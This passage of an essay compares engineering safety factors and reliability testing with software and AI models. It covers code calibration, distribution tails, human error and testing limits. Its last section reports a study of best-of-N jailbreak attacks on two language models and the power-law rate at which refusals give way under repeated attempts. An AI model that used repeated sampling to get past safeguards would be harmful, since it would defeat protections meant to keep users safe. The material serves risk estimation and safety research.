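The American targets go back to *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 National Bureau of Standards study by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Cornell. A58 was the forerunner of ASCE 7.

They did not begin by asking how many collapses the public would accept. They took beams, columns, walls and other members that met the rules of 1979, in steel, concrete, aluminum, masonry and timber, and calculated β for each. The results varied widely with material and type of load. As representative of existing practice they took 3.0 for the weight of the building combined with its occupants or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 when earthquakes were. They then looked for load factors that would reproduce those values. For a floor, the answer was

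1.2 × permanent load + 1.6 × occupancy load

and ASCE 7 still uses these two factors. The calculation would have given each material its own load factors, but many buildings combine steel, concrete and aluminum, and different factors for each would have confused designers. The authors therefore proposed one set of load factors for all materials. The committee for each material could choose its own factor on capacity, and with it its own β.

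Galambos had already argued in 1972 that old designs could be trusted, because the American steel specification had produced satisfactory structures since 1921. He took the lack of serious and consistent complaints as a sign that its probability of failure, whatever it was, was acceptable. Starting a new method from old designs is sensible because it keeps what experience has taught, while the committee can remove some of the unevenness by bringing members with an unusually high or low β closer to the rest.

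It also means that the probabilities are notional. Suppose a committee examines the hanger with an average capacity of 40.2 tons, which has served well for decades. It believes that loads scatter by 15 percent, calculates a β of 4.03 and adopts that as the target. If the loads really scatter by 30 percent, the true β is 2.8, and the hangers fail about ninety times as often as the committee thinks. The new rules still require an average capacity of 40.2 tons, because the committee makes the same mistake in setting the target and in applying it. The hanger is therefore as safe as before, although its calculated failure probability is wrong.

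The 1980 results contain a sign of this. Taken literally, a β of 1.75 means that about 1 member in 25 reaches its limit in an earthquake during the life of the building. The authors suggested four possibilities. The simplified calculations for wind and earthquakes might overstate the danger, so that the real reliability is higher; buildings might be stronger than necessary against gravity; there might be a good reason to accept a lower β for wind and earthquakes; or the factors for those loads might need to go up. The authors saw arguments for and against each and left the question to the profession, keeping the lower values in the meantime.

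European committees faced a similar choice more recently. Formichi cites a calculation in the Joint Research Centre's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* of the load factors that would meet the target most evenly. The factor for permanent loads would drop from 1.35 to 1.20, while the factor for variable loads would rise from 1.50 to 1.60 for occupancy, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The report advised against changing the factors this much because the theory was open to question, there was no record of failures under the existing rules that called for urgent change, and the economic effects could be large.

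Reliability under the Eurocodes therefore still varies a great deal. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, calculated β for members designed with the factors that individual countries had chosen. The results ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. No one could check the second probability against experience, because it depends entirely on the tails of the distributions.

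Vrouwenvelder treats the calculated failure probability as a degree of belief, because engineers lack the data to treat it as a frequency. Ditlevsen and Madsen call the bell curve behind the general form of β a formal mathematical tool that carries no information about the real variables. EN 1990 makes no allowance for gross human error, which is one reason observed collapse rates need not match the calculated ones.

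A notional probability is still useful for comparing designs when the same assumptions apply to all of them, as with two steel beams under one code. Its link to real safety comes from the accepted structures used to set the target, so a committee has to calibrate again for a different kind of structure. The 1980 study therefore limits its factors to buildings and similar structures, and excludes traffic on bridges and sudden loads inside reactor containments.

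## What a safety factor covers that the calculation leaves out

A code committee can work with a notional probability of failure because it has calibrated the number against existing structures. The number predicts how often a part will actually fail only if the tails of the load and capacity distributions are right and few failures come from causes outside the calculation. Neither condition is safe to assume, which is the main argument for using a larger safety factor than the calculation gives.

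### How much depends on the tail

Take the low-scatter part from the earlier example, with a mean capacity of 40 tons, a mean load of 20 tons and standard deviations of 3 tons each. If both are normal, it fails about once in 800,000 loads. Now suppose the load follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Engineers often use this distribution for the largest value in a period, such as a year's strongest gust, and its upper tail is longer than the bell curve's. The probability that a Gumbel load exceeds a high value x is very nearly

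exp(−(x − 18.65) / 2.34)

where 2.34 is 3 × √6/π and 18.65 is 20 − 0.577 × 2.34. Averaging over the normal capacities gives

probability of failure ≈ exp(−(40 − 18.65) / 2.34 + 3² / (2 × 2.34²)) ≈ 0.00025

or about 1 in 4,000. The part is now about 200 times as likely to fail, although its safety factor is still 2 and Cornell's β is still 4.71. The two load distributions are close together where most measurements fall and far apart where the failures are:

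| Share of loads that are heavier | Normal load | Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 24.9 tons | 25.6 tons |
| 1 in 100 | 27.0 tons | 29.4 tons |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29.3 tons | 34.8 tons |
| 1 in 1 million | 34.3 tons | 51.0 tons |

If these were the only two candidates, a hundred measured loads would be enough to choose between them. Picking the curve that made the measurements more probable would give the right answer about 98% of the time, because the Gumbel curve is lopsided in the middle as well as long in the tail.

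Two lopsided distributions are harder to tell apart. The part fails about once in 54,000 loads if the load follows a lognormal distribution, and about once in 140,000 if it follows a gamma distribution, another common choice. Picking the right distribution 19 times in 20 would take nearly 3,000 measured loads. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, notes that tests of materials often provide too little data to separate these two distributions, a problem engineers call distribution arbitrariness.

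Data on ordinary loads don't help at all if the exceptional ones have a different cause. Suppose loads follow the bell curve, except that 1 in 4,000 comes from an accident heavy enough to break any part. An engineer would have to record about 12,000 loads to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one such accident. Confirming a failure rate below 1 in 800,000 directly, with no assumption about shape, takes about 2.5 million loads without a failure. (AI developers face the same arithmetic when they estimate rare failures.)

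Freudenthal and Payne (1964), in *The Structural Reliability of Airframes*, pooled the breaking loads of 170 aircraft structures and panels from 19 groups, each expressed relative to its group's average. A normal distribution fitted well near the average but badly toward the extremes. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, fitted the whole range of the data, about 15 percent either side of the average. But extending it further down implied that some airframes have no strength at all. Freudenthal and Payne therefore switched to a lognormal curve below 80 percent of the average, and acknowledged that only physical reasoning could guide them there.

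For airliners in thunderstorms, the choice made little difference to the total. Gust loads vary so much more than airframe strength that most of the calculated failures happen to airframes of nearly average strength. For fighters, whose critical loads come from the pilot's maneuvers, the weak tail of the strength distribution mattered more.

### Calculated and observed failure rates

Freudenthal and Payne also checked their method against service records. In 66 million flying hours, American and British civil aircraft had 20 failures that were each caused by a single excessive load, or about 3 in every 10 million hours. The calculated rate was of the same order of magnitude, and they called the agreement very good. For the tails of a heavy bomber, the calculated rate did not match the record of only three failures in nearly a million hours of high-altitude flight. They blamed the mismatch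 on a poor estimate of the gust that the tail could bear.

For structures on the ground, Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median of published failure probabilities with the median of observed collapse rates. These are the yearly figures for seven types of structure:

| Structure | Calculated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 |
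| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Retaining walls | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Buildings | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Wind turbines | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 10,600 |
| Nuclear power plants | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 43,000 |

Proske concludes that the calculated probability is typically about twice the observed rate, and attributes the difference to quality control and cautious assumptions. (An eighth row, for stadiums, has a printed ratio of 2.5, but its own figures give 8.5.)

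The table is weaker evidence for the accuracy of the calculations than it appears. In *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) drew the figure for buildings from 21 studies, whose results ranged from about 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 10 billion billion. The median of such widely spread results can be close to the true value even if hardly any of the individual results are. Proske and Schmid say that the studies do not represent the building stock, and three of the 21 were about human failure, which ordinary calculations leave out. The two columns also measure different things. In a calculation, failure usually means that one member passes one limit state, which may cause no lasting damage, whereas a collapse brings down a building or part of it.

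The observed failure rate for buildings excludes failures caused by earthquakes and floods. When Proske and Schmid included them in both the calculated and observed rates, the ratio of calculated to observed failures ranged from just under 1 to well over 20.

A stricter test would compare collapses with the probability that designers aim for. The Eurocode target for an ordinary building is about 1 failure in 770,000 per year, so the observed rate is two and a half times as high. But the observed rate is worldwide, and most buildings weren't designed to the Eurocodes. These comparisons can rule out gross error in the typical calculation, but they can't confirm any particular small probability.

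### What actually brings structures down

Investigators usually trace collapses to human error, and seldom to a chance combination of a high load and a weak part. In *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, Terwel, Boot and Nelisse combined three Dutch collections with 741 cases and attributed about 90 percent to human error. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) examined more than 400 failures and damage cases and found that gross human error was the most frequent cause. In *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, Frühwald attributed about half of the failures to the designer, a quarter to people on the building site and only 11 percent to the quality and production of the wood.

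The best-known survey, by Matousek and Schneider, covered 800 cases. Matousek and Schneider looked at whether anyone had considered the influence that started the damage, according to Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) in *Design of Safe Timber Structures*. In 68 percent of 723 cases, people had overlooked it, treated it wrongly or not treated it thoroughly enough. In another 22 percent, they had considered it and accepted the risk.

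Frühwald and colleagues also reproduce a table by Walker that sorts causes of failure by whether a larger safety factor could have helped. Walker judged that it could not have helped in 90 percent of failures. The most common cause, at 36 percent, was poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure really behaved. Unfavorable variation in the loads, the main subject of reliability theory, accounted for none of the failures.

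These percentages may be biased. The Dutch cases came from a trade newspaper, a voluntary reporting system and arbitration awards, and people go to arbitration because they think someone is at fault. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report shares of 60 to 90 percent across many studies and complain that investigators tend to stop once they have found an error, without asking what led people to make it.

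More importantly, a survey of failures can't show how many errors a safety factor absorbed. If the factors in use have made random failures very rare, nearly all the remaining failures will involve errors, even if the factors also absorb many errors. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 mistakes a year in Dutch building, compared with their 741 recorded cases over more than two decades. Checking must have caught many of those mistakes, and many others were probably trivial, but some presumably remain in buildings that are strong enough to stand anyway.

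For example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the low-scatter parts is made from the wrong steel and has half its intended strength. The flawed parts then have an average capacity of 20 tons, the same as the average load, so about half of them break under their first load. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, about 400 times the calculated rate. With a safety factor of 3, the flawed parts would have an average capacity of 30 tons, fewer than 1 in 100 of them would break, and the overall rate would drop to about 1 in 110,000.

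So Walker's 90 percent is probably too high, since a larger factor would have covered some errors in calculation or construction. Other errors are too large for any affordable factor to cover. In 2003 four roof trusses fell at an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, two weeks after it opened, while carrying a quarter of the snow load in the code. The failure began at a joint that had only 7 of its 33 steel dowels. Ren and colleagues quote an engineer named Allen, who thought that safety factors help but are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Checking that the dowels are in place usually costs less than designing every joint to hold with a fifth of them.

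### Should a probability replace the factor?

Freudenthal argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* that it should. The two 40-ton designs support his argument, since they have the same safety factor of 2 but fail at very different rates.

Hansson, a philosopher, replies that engineers face many dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, he lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theory of the failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The first two can be treated statistically, at least away from the tails. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the engineer's understanding, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing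 proof that a new ship is unsinkable, and an economist who shows that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would still install them because the proof might be wrong.

Defenders of probabilistic design reply that if probability is a degree of belief, an engineer can hold a degree of belief about the model too. Vrouwenvelder considers that this approach should in principle take care of all the uncertainties. Suppose an engineer sees a 1 percent chance that the model of the low-scatter part is badly wrong, in which case the part fails once in 1,000 loads. The overall probability of failure becomes about 1 in 90,000. This better reflects the engineer's uncertainty than 1 in 800,000, but nine tenths of it comes from the engineer's guess about the model. Vrouwenvelder concedes that in practice engineers also rely on other safeguards, including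 quality assurance and robust design, which keeps local damage from spreading.

Yakov Ben-Haim and Isaac Elishakoff took a different route and dropped distributions altogether. In *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics*, a book from 1990, they described uncertainty by bounds on how far quantities can stray, and looked for the worst case within those bounds. Ben-Haim went on to define reliability without probability, as the amount of error that a design can tolerate before it fails. Suppose the 40-ton capacity is too high by some fraction h and the 20-ton load too low by the same fraction. The part is on the point of failing when

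40 × (1 − h) = 20 × (1 + h)

which gives h = 1/3. A safety factor of n tolerates an error of (n − 1)/(n + 1) in both quantities at once, so a factor of 1.5 tolerates 20 percent. This gives the old factor a clear meaning that doesn't depend on any tail.

One objection is that someone still has to decide whether an error of a third is likely, and that judgment closely resembles a probability. The worst case can also be extremely improbable when many quantities have to go wrong together, so designing for it may waste material. Aven and Zio (2011) list several compromises between the two camps, such as interval analysis and imprecise probability. With imprecise probability, an engineer who couldn't choose between the normal and the Gumbel load would give the failure probability as a range, from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 4,000.

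Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They say probabilities are useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, while safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability. The first claim fits the evidence well, because a comparison between two designs can remain valid despite errors that would make an absolute figure useless. The second claim is too strong, because safety factors protect against only some of those dangers.

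### Which unknown causes a factor can cover

Hansson points out that a safety factor typically protects against one way of failing. Engineers may use one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue. A factor can still protect against a cause that nobody thought of if that cause raises the load the engineer multiplied, or lowers the capacity the engineer divided, and if the change is smaller than the reserve. This works because extra load has the same effect on a rope whatever its source.

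The 1985 fall of a China Airlines 747 is an example of an unplanned load. Nobody designs an airliner to fall 30,000 feet, but the fall put more of the same force on the wings that designers had planned for, and the wings had enough reserve strength to withstand it. The Bos en Lommer plaza in Amsterdam may be an example of unexpectedly low capacity. After large cracks appeared in its concrete deck, people evacuated the nearby shops, homes and offices, and investigators found serious flaws in the structure. Terwel and colleagues cite the case because the cracks gave warning, but reserve strength probably helped too, since the flawed deck had not collapsed.

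A safety factor on a bridge's beams doesn't protect against scour, in which a river washes away the ground beneath the bridge's foundations. Proske names rivers as the main cause of bridge collapses, and the German floods of July 2021 brought down at least 62 bridges. Scour can bring down a bridge even when traffic is light and the beams are in perfect condition, and doubling the factor on the beams would only make the deck heavier. Engineers can set a separate margin for scour by making foundations deeper than the erosion they expect, but only once they know that scour is a danger.

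Engineers guard against causes of failure that bypass the safety factor by using separate barriers that are unlikely to fail together. Hansson gives the example of the Swedish plan to put nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround the canister with clay and bury both in deep rock. By the usual standards of risk analysis, all these barriers together would be unnecessary. The clay and rock are there in case the copper fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations.

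## Why safety factors were not carried over to software

Software engineers know of no load that acts on a whole program the way weight acts on a rope, so for most purposes they gave up on safety factors and relied on large numbers of tests instead. Their reasons are relevant to AI models, which are also software, though of an unusual kind.

### One test for a range of loads

A beam that holds 10 tons will also hold 5, so an engineer who has tested it at 10 tons can skip the lighter weights. This works because the beam's response to load is continuous and monotonic. Continuous means that a slightly different load makes the beam sag slightly more or less, so it won't behave quite differently at 7.3 tons than at 7.2 or 7.4. The response is monotonic because more load always produces more sag. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gives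 the everyday example of people who check whether a hammer suits a range of nails by trying it on the smallest and the largest, then trust it for the sizes in between.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why safety factors don't work for programs. In traditional engineering, Parnas wrote, systems are described by continuous functions, so they hold no hidden surprises as long as their components stay within their normal range. Some physical systems, such as circuits with diodes, do jump from one state to another, but they have so few states that engineers can analyze each one. Computer chips have many states, but they consist largely of small circuits repeated many times, which manufacturers can test exhaustively. Large programs don't behave continuously, and they have far more states than chips and little repetition.

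Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give two examples of programs that fail after a long period of working correctly. A program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs can work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps around to zero. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020.

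### Dijkstra's proof

Dijkstra claimed in the same talk that computing has no meaningful measure of distance by which small changes have small effects, and that it never will. Dijkstra (1992), in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, answered a challenge to this claim with a short proof about a memory of n bits, each of which is 0 or 1:

1. The smallest possible change to the memory is to flip one bit.
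2. Suppose that small changes do have small effects, so that flipping one bit moves the stored value by a distance of at most 1.
3. Flipping at most n bits, one after another, turns any pattern of bits into any other.
4. A direct route is never longer than a route with stops (the triangle inequality), so no two stored values can be more than n apart.
5. But n bits can store every whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and the ends of that range are 2ⁿ − 1 apart.

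With 8 bits, step 4 allows a distance of at most 8, while the numbers run from 0 to 255. Flipping some bits must therefore change the number by a large amount. In ordinary binary notation, flipping the first of the eight changes it by 128. A programmer could avoid this by using the bits as a tally, so that the value is the number of 1s. Every flip would then change the value by exactly 1, but counting to 255 would take 255 bits. Dijkstra concedes that his "never" holds only as long as people refuse to use exponentially more bits.

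The proof is correct, but it shows less than the original claim. It concerns arbitrary bit flips in memory, which a program's users rarely make. Changing a reading from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, yet a thermostat program can treat the two readings almost identically. Whether small changes have small effects depends on the program and on which changes matter to its users.

### Nothing to multiply

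A safety factor also needs a quantity to multiply. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that software normally lacks one. They said programs fail because a specific, non-obvious combination of events occurs, not because an identifiable stress is too high. A flight program might, for example, fail only if the pilot abandons a landing in the same tenth of a second that a backup sensor takes over. Testers could repeat either event alone a million times without finding the fault.

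Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers in other fields can treat every difference between the design and the real object as extra stress and cover it with a margin. For software, stress is a vaguer idea and sometimes has no definition at all. The amount of work an operating system has to handle does behave like a load, but nobody clearly understood how it affected the computer's behavior, so "stress testing" was more useful for finding faults than for measuring dependability. The lack of a clear measure of stress also keeps engineers from applying results from one setting to another. Operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to describe the stress at each site that would let engineers convert results between them.

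Some software failures do fit the stress-strength model. The 16-bit counter can count to 65,535, so if a programmer expects 10,000 runs, its safety factor is about 6.5. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because guidance software from the Ariane 4 produced a horizontal velocity value too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. A larger margin for that number would have prevented the failure. But a program contains thousands of such limits, and adding margin to one does not protect the others, just as stronger beams do not protect a bridge from scour.

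Capacity also differs between physical parts and software. Daniels and Tudor point out that safety factors cover corrosion, fatigue and variation in manufacturing, none of which affects software. A program's faults are therefore present from the first day, and because all copies are identical, every copy has them.

### Testing in place of margins

Engineers who wanted a failure probability for software turned to statistical testing, running the program on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use. A program may always give the same answer to the same input, but its surroundings supply inputs unpredictably, so failures still occur at random times, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The probability of failure is the share of inputs received in use that the program mishandles.

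This resembles the interference integral, because each input is weighted by how often it occurs, as each load was. But F(x), which was the chance that the part is too weak for load x, is now 0 or 1 for each input. Inputs also have no scale of severity along which F(x) rises, so testers can't run only the hardest case and skip the rest.

Suppose the program fails on a random input with probability p. It handles n independent inputs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99 percent confidence that the true probability is below p, testers need a run so long that a program with a failure probability of p would complete it only 1 time in 100:

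(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.01) is −4.6 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 95 percent confidence the 4.6 becomes 3.0, which gave the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 for the chatbot's refusals. The same rule holds for a failure rate per hour, with hours of running in place of inputs.

| Target | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence |
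|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 failure in 100,000 demands | 460,000 demands |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The last row is civil aviation's target for potentially catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that meeting it would still leave about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the target isn't excessive. But the 4.6 billion hours of testing it requires is about 525,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 52 years, but Butler and Finelli say that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini get a similarly discouraging answer with a Bayesian method, which updates an observer's prior beliefs. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000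 hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures too.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't improve reliability enough. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Reliability grew more slowly than testing time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

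Statistical testing is practical for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to test it against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions is only 16 days. At the time of their 1993 paper, draft guidance for British nuclear plants also kept the target within reach of testing, since designers were never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Aviation authorities instead excluded software faults from their target of one in a billion, and their software guidance, DO-178, prescribes good practice without assigning a failure rate.

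A program that has passed 46,000 representative demands has no known safety margin for unrepresentative ones. Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most software failure rates, because a program's stored data and environment keep changing and p may not stay the same from one run to the next. The leap-day program supports their argument, since no amount of testing in 2017 would have revealed its fault unless the testers had changed the date.

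### Programs that are continuous enough

Other computer scientists thought that the contrast with beams was overdrawn. In 2002, Dick Hamlet, who worked on the theory of software testing, proposed several definitions of continuity for programs and examined what testers could infer from continuity. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012), Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman showed that many everyday computations are continuous in the mathematical sense. If each number in a list changes by at most 1, each number in the sorted list also changes by at most 1, even though the sorting program is full of branches where it does one thing or another. A branch does not break continuity if both sides give nearly the same result where the program switches between them.

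Sorting is Lipschitz continuous, which means that changing the input by d changes the output by at most K × d, for some fixed number K. This bound can supply a safety margin. If a controller's output is 6 units from a dangerous value and K is 2, any input error smaller than 3 units is safe.

A program can be continuous in one output and not in another. Suppose a navigation program compares a route of 10.0 miles with one of 10.1. A detour that adds 0.2 miles to the first route changes the shortest distance by only 0.1, but it sends the driver down a different road. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and offer their method for finding the parts that are. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on their work, argues that testing succeeds at all because programmers prefer behavior that is easy to reason about, and so tend toward continuity.

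There is also evidence that failures cluster. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, mapped 30 known faults in two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor. Every fault affected a connected region of inputs, often angular or elongated, so a passed test is some evidence about nearby inputs. When the inputs drifted in small steps, as temperatures and pressures do, faster changes shortened the time between failures, so the speed of change acted somewhat like a load. However, the programs were simple, and many of the faults were large ones that developers had already caught. Bishop expected that a single fault in a more complex program could produce many separate failure regions.

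### Claims of perfection

A simple enough program might contain no faults, whereas any beam will break under some load. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) base an argument on this possibility in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. The argument was prompted by the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, while the backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

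Multiplying the two failure probabilities would be a mistake, as it was for the two parts sharing a load, since some demands are hard for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby multiply different quantities. Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the backup has any fault at all. Assume pessimistically that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. Then

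probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the backup either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of which demand arrives. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and an assessor puts pB at 1 in 100, both fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Justifying pB is difficult and has to rest on the simplicity of the design, mathematical proof and testing. An assessor's doubts about pA and pB may also be linked, which complicates the calculation.

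Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after about twenty years and found its basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but other doubts remained, such as whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software that judged each answer was correct. They also gave more weight to evidence that software has no faults, since good development practice is meant to leave none and is little help in estimating how often any remaining ones will cause a failure. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone could demonstrate, but they replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

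### How a neural network compares

Unlike the programs Parnas had in mind, a neural network computes a continuous function. It represents its input as lists of numbers and passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple curves. A small enough change in those numbers makes only a small change in the scores that a language model gives to each possible next word, although the change may have to be very small.

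But users send the model text, which it receives as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), and no token lies halfway between "do" and "don't". Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, proved that for any program described as a series of discrete steps, including the one with the leap-day fault, some smooth function agrees with it on every state the program can be in. So the smoothness of a network's function does not guarantee that it will treat two similar requests alike.

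Counting changed words doesn't give a useful distance either. Adding "not" to an instruction should be able to reverse the response, so changing a single word must sometimes have a large effect, like changing one of Dijkstra's bits. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) points out that, in machine learning models as in programs, a small change in raw data may leave the properties people care about unchanged or alter them considerably. It proposes comparing properties of the inputs with properties of the outputs. For a chatbot, that could mean measuring how insistent a request is, but someone would first have to define a scale of insistence.

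The model's actions are discrete as well, since an AI agent either sends an email or doesn't. If it always takes the highest-scoring option, a tiny change in the scores can switch the action. Developers often have the model choose at random in proportion to its scores instead, so each input has an elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior. This probability might climb from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 as a user becomes more insistent, which would give testers a gradual warning, like the sag of a beam. Ordinary programs seldom give such a warning, because an input that works usually works every time, with no sign of how close it is to failing. Experiments must establish whether the elicitation probability climbs steadily, and researchers have begun to measure how models respond to increasing pressure.

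## Whether there is a single load on a learned disposition

The main load on a mine rope is the weight hanging from it. But most parts carry several loads at once, and engineers must combine them into one number before calculating a safety factor. They can do this if they know how much of one load does the same harm as a given amount of another. A safety factor for an AI model's behavior would need a similar conversion, for example between repeated attempts and bad examples in the prompt.

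### Combining loads in engineering

A floor beam is an easy case. The building's own weight and the people in it both press down on the beam and bend it, so the American code can add the two after multiplying each by its own factor. A drive shaft is harder because it bends and twists at the same time. Bending stretches the steel on one side, which engineers call tension, while twisting makes layers of it slide past each other, which they call shear. A given amount of shear does more harm than the same amount of tension, so engineers combine them into an equivalent stress:

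equivalent stress = √(tension² + 3 × shear²)

With 100 megapascals of each, the equivalent stress is 200. If the steel starts to deform permanently at 300, the safety factor is 1.5.

The formula works because a ductile metal, one that stretches before it breaks, starts to deform permanently when the energy that distorts its shape reaches a critical value. Any two mixtures of tension and shear with the same distortion energy are therefore equally severe. Equal pressure from all sides doesn't count, because it shrinks the metal without changing its shape. The formula also predicts that permanent deformation starts in pure shear at 58 percent of the stress needed in tension, so engineers can test whether it holds for a new alloy by twisting a sample.

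Where no such law is available, engineers measure the exchange rate. For a thin aircraft panel under two loads at once, Engineering Library's *Analysis of Plates* gives the condition for buckling as

R₁ˣ + R₂ʸ = 1

Each R is one of the stresses divided by the value at which that stress alone would buckle the panel. The exponents x and y have to come from experiments, and they depend on the type of panel and how it is loaded.

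Even a correct formula doesn't settle the safety factor. Iowa State University's *Goodman and Soderberg Failure Criteria* poses a problem about a steel part under a steady tension of 10.5 units, with a stress that swings 8.72 units above and below it. (The unit is a thousand pounds per square inch.) The part eventually breaks from fatigue if

swing / 21.8 + steady tension / 80 = 1

At present the left side is 0.53. How far the part is from failure depends on what increases:

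| What increases | Safety factor |
|---|---|
| Steady tension only | 4.6 |
| Swing only | 2.2 |
| Both in proportion | 1.9 |

An engineer has to predict how a part's use might change before stating a safety factor. *Machine Design* (2021), a textbook, bases the factor on an assumption about how the two stresses may vary in service.

### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

Engineers can also measure the wrong load. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell that November. Its designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles an hour, according to an article in STRUCTURE magazine, but it fell in a wind of 42 miles an hour. The steady push of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so the bridge should have withstood about eight times the push it met when it fell.

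The Tacoma Narrows Bridge probably could have withstood the wind as a static load. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reproduces the findings of the federal board of inquiry, which concluded that the bridge was well designed and built to resist static forces, including wind. The board blamed oscillations, which the bridge's extreme flexibility allowed, and warned that the usual criteria for static forces may not apply to dynamic ones.

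The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had been moving up and down since construction. On the last morning a cable band slipped and the deck began to twist, tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* explains that the twisting deck changed the flow of air around it so that the air twisted it further, an effect called flutter. Engineers still dispute the details, but AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* cites an analysis that distinguishes flutter from resonance because flutter keeps growing with wind speed.

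Wind speed was therefore a reasonable measure of load, but the designers had compared it with the wrong capacity. The bridge had a large reserve against sideways force but none against flutter. Leading designers of the 1930s blamed earlier collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the bridge fell, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed a century of suspension bridges that wind had damaged or destroyed, and wrote that the profession had forgotten them.

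### Repeated attempts and temperature

Littlewood and Strigini object that stress on software is often undefined. This objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can plot unwanted behavior against several countable quantities. The models in these experiments are small or have since been superseded, so the shapes of the curves matter more than their values.

The clearest curve is for repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested 159 harmful requests on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three automated attack methods. The share of requests that had still not succeeded after N attempts fell roughly as a power law:

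share still holding ≈ C × N⁻ᵈ

With one method against GPT-4.1-mini, the share dropped from 16.7 percent after 200 attempts to 7.4 percent after 1,000. That makes d about 0.5, so quadrupling the attempts halves the share. With another method, it dropped from 33.1 to 24.8 percent, which makes d about 0.2. The curve flattens because requests with a high elicitation probability succeed early, just as the weakest ropes in a batch break first. The curve is also regular enough to extrapolate. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

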